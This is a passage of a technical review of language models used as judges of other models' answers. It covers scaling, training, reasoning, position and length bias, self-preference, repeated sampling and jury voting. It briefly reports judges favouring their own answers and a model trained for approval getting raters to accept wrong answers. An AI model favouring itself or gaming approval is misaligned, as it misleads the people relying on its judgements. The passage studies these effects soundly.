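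*JudgeProfile*, by researchers from Meta and three universities, compared 21 judges, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on 11,765 pairs. About two thirds of the labels record human preferences, and most of the others come from benchmarks such as RewardBench and JudgeBench. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 47.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 59.3% at 2 billion, 63.8% at 4 billion, 66.7% at 9 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. Accuracy was slightly lower in the larger models, at 69.0% for 122 billion and 69.1% for 397 billion.

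The plateau depends on how one counts parameters. The two largest Qwen3.5 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 122B model uses about 10 billion and the 397B model about 17 billion, while the 27B model uses all of its parameters for every token. Sorted by the number in use, the four largest judges improve at every step, from 66.7% at 9 billion to 69.0% at 10 billion, 69.1% at 17 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. However, the researchers screened the pairs using Qwen3.5-27B's own verdicts, relying only on verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, and this may have favoured that model.

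Counting parameters differently does not explain all of the results. The largest judge in the study, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and got the highest score, 72.7%. Gemma 4 31B, with about a ninetieth as many parameters, got 71.6%.

Repeatability follows size even less closely. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the most repeatable of 17 judges on MT-Bench was Qwen 3 8B, with a coefficient of 0.992, against 0.932 for GPT-5.4 and 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested a related property, whether verdicts stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and found no consistent gain from a fourfold increase in size among Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. However, the two smaller judges had more tasks than the largest on which they contradicted themselves so often under an unchanged prompt that the researchers could not measure the effect of rewording.

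### Training as a substitute for size

A small model trained to judge can outperform a large one without that training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

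The best score in Malik and colleagues' comparison, 84.1%, came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Size still helped when the training stayed the same. Of two reward models that the team trained, the one with 8 billion parameters scored 72.8% and the one with 70 billion scored 76.1%. But the Skywork model beat the larger one by eight points with about a ninth of the parameters.

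The averages don't show that each model did better in a different domain. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% and the Skywork model 77.6%. On "focus", which tests whether an answer stays on the question, the Skywork model scored 98.4% and Gemini 80.5%. A small model can learn to recognise off-topic answers from examples, but checking a calculation seems to depend more on the general ability that large models have.

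Training also helps a judge learn whose preferences it is supposed to predict. *JudgeProfile* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 35,156 labelled pairs from the same sources as the test pairs, and the model's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.9%. This is about the same as the 72.7% that Kimi K3, which is about 700 times larger, achieved without such training. *JudgeProfile* also tested a lighter method that leaves the model unchanged and learns only how much weight to give each of 87 features, such as clarity or level of detail, in the final choice. This raised the 4B judge's accuracy to 69.5%.

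These gains suggest that many of an untrained judge's "errors" on preference data arise because it weighs qualities differently from the raters. It may detect that one answer is more detailed and the other more concise, but extra parameters do not supply information about which quality the raters valued more. Both larger judges and the 4B judge would lack this information for a new group of raters, so the 4B judge's advantage is probably limited to the sources it was trained on.

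*FairJudge* (2026) adds purpose-trained judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They agreed with PandaLM's human annotations substantially more often than general-purpose models of similar size. Results varied across benchmarks and measures, and the researchers do not claim that accuracy rises steadily with size.

### Newer judges, with and without reasoning

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, with ordinary judges released after Norman and colleagues' study, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The ordinary judges' results also form a useful series because two of these models ran both with and without reasoning. All figures are percentages correct.

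| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 81.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | – |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | – |

The first three rows show the same pattern as Norman and colleagues' data. The accuracy of the 4B model and GPT-5.6 differs by 19 points on JudgeBench but by only 1.6 points on MT-Bench. Human preference labels distinguish between newer judges no better than they did between older ones.

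With reasoning turned on, the 4B model gained 18 points on JudgeBench and matched GPT-5.6 answering immediately. Some of the apparent effect of size in other studies could therefore come from how much the judge writes before its verdict. The comparison is somewhat rough, because Subramanian ran the small reasoning judge with the answers in only one order and had to cut its reasoning short in 26% to 63% of cases, depending on the test set. When all the judges reasoned, the larger ones still scored higher on JudgeBench, at 93.1% and 94.7% against 84.0%.

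Reasoning matters less when the task is easy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares ten reasoning models on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and on marking 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Lowering the reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. Average accuracy on the question-and-answer pairs was 96.5%, which left little for extra reasoning to improve. The choice of model was the largest source of variation on both tasks, ahead of the prompt and the rating scale.

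### Replacing a judge

If judges do improve, their users will want to upgrade them. A system's score can then change even though its answers have stayed the same, and users cannot tell why from the score alone. Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", and human rating programmes also face it when they change staff. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or be strong in different subjects. The software that extracts verdicts from its replies may also handle them differently.

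Even a straightforward improvement in the judge makes the comparison invalid. Suppose a chatbot gives the better answer in 70% of its contests with a rival. A judge that is right 75% of the time, and errs equally in both directions, will give it the win in 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of contests. A judge that is right 90% of the time will give it the win in 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 66%. Switching to the better judge makes the chatbot appear to improve by six percentage points, even though it hasn't changed. A chatbot that gives the better answer in 30% of contests would appear to get worse, dropping from 40% to 34%.

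In this example, the two chatbots stay in the same order when the judge changes. Thakur and colleagues' trivia test shows that this can also happen with real judges, since Mistral 7B ranked the nine models correctly even though it misgraded many answers. But the order stays the same only if errors affect all the systems equally. If the old judge favoured long answers and the new one does not, systems that write long answers will drop in the ranking, and no one will be able to tell from the scores which ranking was wrong.

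Comparisons between published studies have the same weakness. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues report 83.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Subramanian reports 70.1% for the later Haiku 5.5. The newer model is unlikely to be a much worse judge. Subramanian's judges gave only a verdict and a probability, while Norman and colleagues' judges also wrote out their reasoning, and the two studies scored the verdicts differently. Tan and colleagues dealt with this within their own study by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the model.

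The safest remedy is to keep the old answers and have both judges score them. The difference between their scores measures the effect of replacing the judge, and a sample with independently checked answers can show which judge is more accurate. Yang and colleagues also want reports to state how many verdicts the software could read, how it treated ties and unreadable replies, and how often the verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Re-scoring is possible only while the old judge is still available. Norman and colleagues point out that companies sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, so a judge can be replaced while its name stays the same.

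### Answers beyond the labellers' competence

Scoring a judge requires labeled items, so all these experiments cover only answers that a person or program could label. JudgeBench contains only questions that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sometimes got right. Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%, which leaves about 19 errors in 350 pairs. With so few errors, a handful of wrong labels could change the ranking of the best judges.

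Cleaning a test set can remove its hardest cases. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models check each answer independently, and assigned a label only when they agreed. This discards answers that are difficult to verify, including those where one model detected an error that the other missed. The test therefore can't measure a more capable judge's advantage on those answers. If both models made the same mistake, the judge would be marked wrong for a correct judgement.

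The rise in JudgeBench scores from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 is good evidence that newer judges are better at checking answers that can also be checked by other means. The scores don't show how often judges err on a long proof or a large program that the labellers could not have assessed themselves. Human labels become doubtful on much easier tasks than these. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after a model had been trained for approval, and a judge scored against their verdicts would have been marked down each time it correctly rejected one of those answers.

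## Bias tests on small and large judges

Accuracy scores show how often a judge errs but not why. To isolate one cause, researchers change one feature that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, their length or their author, and count how often the verdict changes. Larger judges are less influenced by some of these features but not by others.

### Position

The simplest test shows a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. A judge that compares only their content will pick the same answer both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different answer the second time. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first is from one half.

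The two measures can differ because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others has little overall bias. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 on MT-Bench, yet its verdict changed on 18.1% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Part of that is probably noise, since its consistency scores imply that two runs on the same pair in the same order disagreed about 11% of the time.

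Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, was the study's most repeatable judge (0.992) but also had the highest position bias (0.192). Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high repeatability and high bias the "consistency–bias paradox".

The bias scores are hard to reconcile with the flip rates. If a judge always names a winner, each flipped pair gives the favoured position two wins instead of one, so position bias cannot exceed half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so its bias could be at most 0.095, about half the reported value. The reported value for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also about twice its limit. Perhaps the researchers used a different scale or treated ties differently. Under the stated formula, it is possible that neither judge exceeds the 0.10 threshold that Norman and colleagues set for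 severe bias. The flip rates still support their point, because Qwen 3 8B hardly ever changed its verdict on a rerun but changed it on 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped.

Position bias does not shrink steadily with model size. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.015 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.004 for Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias of all 21 judges, 0.002, far below the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Pro could reason briefly before answering and Flash could not. Among OpenAI's models, bias rose over three successive flagships, from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini had only 0.013.

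Flip rates also depend on how hard the pairs are. The average across 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped on about 2% of pairs there, less often than on MT-Bench. Order probably matters mostly when a judge can't tell which answer is better. If so, capability reduces position bias only on questions the judge can answer.

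Yang and colleagues found a similar link on LLMBar when they compared eight judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families. Qwen3 1.7B had a flip rate of 32.0%, while the four MiniMax releases ranged from 11.7% to 14.7%, with the newest, M2.7, the highest. Accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. The result also comes from only one test set and two model families.

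The usual remedy for position bias is to randomize the order of the answers. Suppose system X gives the better answer in 70% of its contests with system Y, and the judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 20% of cases, spread evenly across the contests, and is right in the rest. If X always comes first, it wins 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76% of contests. If it always comes second, it wins 56%. With a random order it wins 66%, so position no longer favours either system, but the result still understates X's lead.

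Randomizing the order of the answers does not make any individual verdict more reliable. In a fifth of the contests, chance now picks the winner instead of a fixed preference for one position, still regardless of quality. This is acceptable for a league table, but not if the verdict decides which answer a user sees. Running both orders doubles the cost and identifies the affected pairs, but it does not show which answer is better, so whoever runs the judge has to record a tie or ask another rater.

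### Length

Two of the 2026 audits appear to disagree on verbosity bias. Norman and colleagues report that it has almost disappeared, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues found an effect of roughly 0.13 even in the MiniMax judges, compared with 0.547 in Qwen3 1.7B.

Norman and colleagues left the answers unchanged and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, while Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless filler to an answer and measured how much this moved the verdicts. Only the second method changes length while keeping the content the same. A correlation can make a judge's length bias look larger or smaller than it is. For example, if better answers are longer because they contain more, even a perfectly fair judge would show a positive correlation.

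The correlations are also suspiciously small. If the true correlation were zero, sampling error across 2,391 pairs would typically produce values of about 0.02 in either direction, or about 0.014 if both orders count as separate observations. Yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. The judges all saw the same pairs, so their errors are not independent, but the way the correlations were calculated could also explain the small values. Each pair appeared in both orders. If the calculation did not reverse the length difference when the answers swapped places, a judge that chose the same answer both times would contribute one verdict for each position, and any preference for length would cancel out.

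Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved, because they used only one prompt and one measure. The padding test is better evidence on whether size helps. It suggests that stronger judges are much less sensitive to filler, though it still affects them.

### Planted cues

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve biases with JudgeBiasBench, which is unrelated to JudgeBench. They started from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For seven of the biases, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, adding an irrelevant but appealing feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The feature might be extra length, an impressive citation, neat formatting or a confident tone. For the "bandwagon" test, the answers stayed the same and the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse one. A second Gemini model discarded rewritten pairs if the ranking no longer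 seemed to hold. Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found the original ranking intact in 97.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

sensitivity = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / verdicts that were correct before it

Counting only verdicts that were correct at first helps to separate bias from ignorance, but it does not remove noise. A judge that tossed a coin each time would change half of those verdicts. Counting the wrong verdicts that become correct offers a check, because noise produces some of these changes and attraction to the planted cue should not.

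Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Its net loss of accuracy was 2.1 percentage points, much less than its sensitivity of 10.2% suggests. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones, a net loss of 21.5 points. The table gives sensitivity rates in per cent for seven general-purpose judges, with the net loss calculated from the same counts.

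| Judge | Length | Citations | Race | All twelve | Net loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 21.7 | 35.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2 | 20.9 | 28.8 | 26.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 29.5 | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
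| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 2.1 |

The stronger judges resisted false citations well. Length still changed nearly a third of o4-mini's correct verdicts, which is further reason to doubt that verbosity bias has disappeared. Results for race improved least, and o4-mini was more sensitive to it than GPT-3.5 Turbo. That test added a statement such as "I am black" before the better answer. A judge might reasonably penalize the statement as irrelevant, or as false coming from a chatbot, so the result may overstate prejudice.

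None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. Two scalar reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama had almost identical accuracy on the unaltered pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but sensitivities of 11.4% and 23.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to larger and cleaner training data. Prometheus 7B had the highest sensitivity of all, 42.4%, even though it was trained specifically as a judge.

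Zhou and colleagues also ran a size sweep, with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Sensitivity to the planted cues fell noticeably with size among judges that write out a verdict. Among scalar reward models, it was low at every size and barely changed. But the researchers had first trained all of these models to resist the cues, using their own method, so the sweep provides little evidence about how size affects judges used as released.

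That training reduced the sensitivity of Qwen2.5 7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained judge was also more accurate with the misleading cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%), whereas a judge that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate in both cases. In the rewritten training pairs, the cue always appeared in the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. The sensitivity rate does not measure this opposite bias. Larger models could be better at learning this shortcut.

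### Self-preference

Testing for self-preference is harder, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. If a strong model compares its answers with those of weaker models and chooses its own 80% of the time, its answers may be better in 80% of cases. Counting how often judges choose their own answers will therefore make stronger models look more biased even if all judges are fair.

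Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer text because they recognise it as their own. All three models could pick out their own text more often than chance. When the researchers used further training to raise or lower this ability, the models' preference for their own text changed in proportion. If larger models recognise their own writing more easily, this bias should grow with size.

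*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a simpler explanation: judges favour text they would have been likely to produce themselves, whoever wrote it. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, measured against human ratings. Both studies used open-ended writing, where it is hard to tell how much of a model's preference for its own text is deserved.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead used questions with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. To separate the judges' deserved preference for their own answers from undeserved preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

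The larger judges were generally more accurate, and most of their self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that the model judged well, because a judge that always chose its own answer would get the same score if that answer were correct in 96.6% of the pairs.

The more revealing measure covers only the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right:

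harmful self-preference = such pairs in which the judge chose its own answer / all such pairs

When its own answer was the wrong one in a pair, Qwen2.5 72B still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in factual knowledge. This rate tended to be higher for judges that were better at the task. But stronger judges give fewer wrong answers, so they can still wrongly favour themselves in fewer pairs overall. For example, a strong judge whose answer is the wrong one in 10% of pairs, and who chooses it in 86% of those, would wrongly favour itself in 8.6% of all pairs. A weak judge whose answer is the wrong one in 50% of pairs, and who chooses it in half of those, would do so in 25%.

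Even the 86% may not reflect favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong will often find the same wrong reasoning convincing when it acts as judge, and might accept it from any source. A strong model also makes its errors on harder questions than a weak model does, so the two judges' rates are measured on different problems. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses the first objection with a control group of comparable verdicts in which neither answer is the judge's own. Subtracting this baseline substantially reduced the reported bias, whatever the judge's size or accuracy. Much of the apparent self-preference was therefore general uncertainty about difficult items.

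*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from size. It compares each judge's scores with reference ("gold") judgments of the same answers, so that a judge isn't counted as biased for rating its own good answers highly. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger judges' self-preference was closer to zero.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, came to a different conclusion in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the answers. They treated two answers to the same request as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal answers from other models, in both orders. Self-preference is the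 share of these pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs from other models in which it chose a designated answer both times.

Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others and three showed no significant bias. Scores ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favoured others, to +0.307 for Meituan's large model LongCat-Flash-Chat, which favoured itself. Size did not predict the score. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters but scored +0.024 and +0.226. Llama models favoured others more as they grew, from −0.001 at 3 billion parameters to −0.151 at 70 billion. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that greater capability is often unrelated to low bias or associated with more bias.

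The smallest Llama's near-perfect score is an artefact of position bias. When comparing other models' answers, it chose the designated answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time. Because the formula counts each pair once in each direction, this implies a consistent choice in about 1.4% of pairs. In the rest, its choice depended on the order of the answers, so it could not consistently favour any model's answers, including its own.

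The baseline also does not remove a judge's general preferences in style, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. Since each pair counts in both directions, the baseline equals half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's preferences. A model that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The negative scores could likewise arise when a model's preferences as a judge differ from the way it writes.

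The test for calling two answers equal is also rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. On a sample chosen to be difficult, the resulting classification matched the human experts' classification in 79.8% of pairs.

These differences in method account for most of the disagreement about size. Across all of a judge's work, undeserved self-preference can shrink as the model grows, because fewer of its own answers are wrong. *Beyond the Surface* measures this improvement. Chen and colleagues' harmful rate excludes it by covering only the judge's errors, and a strong model often still rates the reasoning behind its errors as convincing. Yang, Hu and colleagues also exclude it, because they compare only answers of supposedly equal quality. Those answers differ largely in style, and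 there is no obvious reason why a larger model should be more neutral about style.

Changing how the judge reaches its verdict also reduces self-preference. In Chen and colleagues' tests, harmful self-preference fell when the judge reasoned before answering, and it was lowest in models trained to produce long reasoning. Yang, Hu and colleagues had the most biased judges pick a separate winner for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then decided the overall winner by majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Developers can avoid self-preference more directly by using another company's model as the judge, although models from different companies may still make the same errors.

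## Experiments that spend more computation on each verdict

Instead of paying for a larger judge, a developer can have the same judge do more work on each item. The judge can reason at length before it answers, or give its verdict several times. Several judges can also vote, or a cheap judge can settle the easy items and pass the rest to a more expensive one. Reasoning can help a judge notice mistakes. Combining verdicts helps only if they are wrong on different items, and judges share many of their errors.

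### Training a judge to reason

Most judges will reason before the verdict if prompted to, but developers can also train them to reason better. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This training requires pairs of answers in which the better one is known, so the researchers created 22,000 pairs without human raters. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with a wrong final result. For 17,000 questions from chatbot users, a model wrote an altered version of the question and answered it, and that answer was used as the worse answer to the original question.

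The training then repeats three steps:

1. The judge reads a pair and makes several attempts at judging it, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
2. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if it names the better answer and 0 if it does not.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that group of attempts, and adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely.

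Although nobody graded their reasoning, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck each response, presumably because these habits led to correct verdicts more often.

The table compares the trained judges with the original Llama models. It also includes Llama models that were not trained specifically to judge, but were trained on 800,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. PPE is a collection of test sets with 10,200 human preference votes from Chatbot Arena and 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. All figures are percentages correct, and on JudgeBench a verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the two responses shown in either order.

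| Judge | PPE, human votes | PPE, checked answers | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56.4 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 8B, general reasoning | 59.4 | 58.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama 8B, trained as a judge | 60.3 | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B | 65.9 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
| Llama 70B, general reasoning | 66.1 | 71.1 | 46.0 |
| Llama 70B, trained as a judge | 66.3 | 72.9 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 68.0 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

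Training as a judge added roughly ten points on JudgeBench for both the 8B and 70B models, but the original 70B model still beat the trained 8B judge on all three tests. DeepSeek-R1 beat both trained judges without judge training. General reasoning practice raised accuracy on PPE's checked answers but not on JudgeBench, where scores fell slightly, by an amount within chance.

At 70 billion parameters, judge training added 7.2 points on the checked answers but only 0.4 on the human votes. Reasoning can help a judge find a wrong step in a calculation, but neither reasoning nor extra parameters give it information about what users like.

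DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek's judge with 27 billion parameters, used far more data. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 1.27 million judging examples and then applied reinforcement learning to another 237,000. It scored 62.2% on PPE overall, compared with 59.8% for the trained Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and 69.6% for the one with 70 billion. Whitehouse and colleagues credit the larger Llama judge's lead to better training data and methods, but it is also more than twice the size of DeepSeek-GRM. Their comparison with EvalPlanner better isolates the effect of the training algorithm, because EvalPlanner used the same Llama models and the same pairs. Their method beat EvalPlanner by 5.7 points at 8 billion parameters and by 1.7 at 70 billion.

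### What the extra tokens buy

The 8B judges' reasoning settled at about 500 tokens per comparison. A variant that scores one answer at a time needed 300 to 400 tokens per answer, or 600 to 800 per pair, compared with about 1,000 for a pairwise judge that reads both orders. On JudgeBench, this variant ranked 57.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 45.4% for the best pairwise version, which was rewarded in training only when it was right in both orders. The single-answer variant can't favour whichever answer comes first, because it never sees the two together, but it gave both answers the same score in 8% of pairs.

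Whitehouse and colleagues also took 32 verdicts from each pairwise judge and used the majority verdict. This raised the PPE score from 59.8% to 61.3% for the 8B judge and from 69.6% to 70.4% for the 70B judge. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 32 verdicts from the 8B judge take between three and four times as much computation as one from the 70B judge, if each verdict is about the same length. A single 70B verdict was still eight points more accurate than the majority of 32 8B verdicts.

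Newer judges already reason by default, which leaves less to gain from more effort. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran fast, lower-priced judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at default effort and again at high effort. High effort raised the cost of OpenAI's judge by about a quarter and more than doubled that of Google's. At default effort, the judges were significantly more accurate than a cheap classifier in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. At high effort, they were significantly more accurate in two and significantly less accurate in three.

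Every judge in that experiment used some reasoning, so it measures only the effect of adding more. It also scored the judges against human ratings of essays, dialogues and similar texts, which often take little reasoning to judge. By contrast, Subramanian found an 18-point gain for a small judge by turning reasoning on, and tested it on questions with a checkable answer.

### Asking the same judge again

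A single verdict is partly random, because language models normally choose their words at random from the likely ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this randomness by having two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority for that question. The verdicts hardly varied on about half of the questions, but on the rest nearly a quarter went against the majority.

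Yagubyan then calculated how often a smaller number of trials would give the same majority as all 50:

| Questions | Trials for 90% probability | Trials for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 stable ones | 1 | 3 |
| The 15 unstable ones | 15 | more than 50 |

The often-quoted figure of 11 trials is therefore an average over questions that need very different numbers of trials. Running the same number on every question wastes most of the trials, and Yagubyan recommends a first round of five to ten to find the questions with close verdicts. The answers were also chosen to be close in quality, so an ordinary test set should contain fewer questions with unstable verdicts.

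The target in this experiment is the judge's own majority verdict, so the experiment measures repeatability rather than correctness. The target is also uncertain on the closest questions. If a judge prefers one answer 52% of the time in the long run, the majority of 50 trials will often favor the other answer.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored "response A" on 21 questions, which Yagubyan reports as position bias. But the trials randomized the order of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, so it may have preferred its own answers.

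Setting the temperature to zero takes much less computation than voting and removes part of the variation. The share of verdicts against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some randomness remains, probably because of how the company's servers group requests and round numbers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger judge from another company. Also at temperature zero, it judged 50 pairs ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, two runs contradicted each other about a third of the time.

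In all ten runs, however, the same model won overall. Yagubyan warns that a single run of a 100-question test will contain about 14 verdicts that differ from the majority, enough to reverse close rankings. But those deviations go in both directions, so they partly cancel out. If 13.6% of verdicts differed independently, a system's total would typically vary by only about three questions from run to run, which matters when two systems are two points apart but not when they are ten apart.

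### Juries and error correlation

Voting raises accuracy, as opposed to repeatability, only if the voters tend to be wrong on different items. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Three independent judges would therefore reach 89.6%, and five would reach 94.2%.

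Real judges find the same items hard. To allow for this, let q be the probability that a judge gives the right verdict on a particular item. On an easy item q is close to 1, and on a misleading one it is close to 0. A majority of three judges is right on that item with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). The jury's overall accuracy is the average of this probability over all items, so it depends on how q is distributed.

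Yang and colleagues, in their comparison of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, assume that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1), where p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the error correlation. If ρ is 0, every item has the same q and the errors are independent. As ρ approaches 1, every q approaches 0 or 1, so the jurors are all right or all wrong together. For three jurors, the average simplifies to:

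jury accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the gain is 0.096 × 0.09 / 1.7, or about half a percentage point. The table gives the accuracy of juries whose members are each right 80% of the time.

| ρ | Three jurors | Five jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.3 | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

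Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between jurors removes more than 60% of the gain from using three. Adding more jurors recovers little of it, because the new ones mostly repeat the verdicts already given.

Yang and colleagues measured much higher correlations on LLMBar. When they sampled the same judge several times, ρ ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Juries of up to five votes barely improved accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B scored 46.3% alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five, a gain of eight pairs out of 419. The formula predicts a tiny decline for a judge that is right less than half the time, so this gain is probably luck.

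Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The beta formula reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4. This improvement is slightly less impressive than it looks because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes they were predicting.

A judge that nearly always repeats its verdict on an item gains little or nothing from a majority vote over its own repeated verdicts. On a two-way choice, two verdicts from the same judge on the same item agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the probability that a verdict is right and ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts' correctness. A judge that is right 80% of the time with ρ = 0.95 agrees with itself 98.4% of the time, so it looks very reliable in a repeatability test even though voting would correct few or none of its errors.

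### Juries of different models

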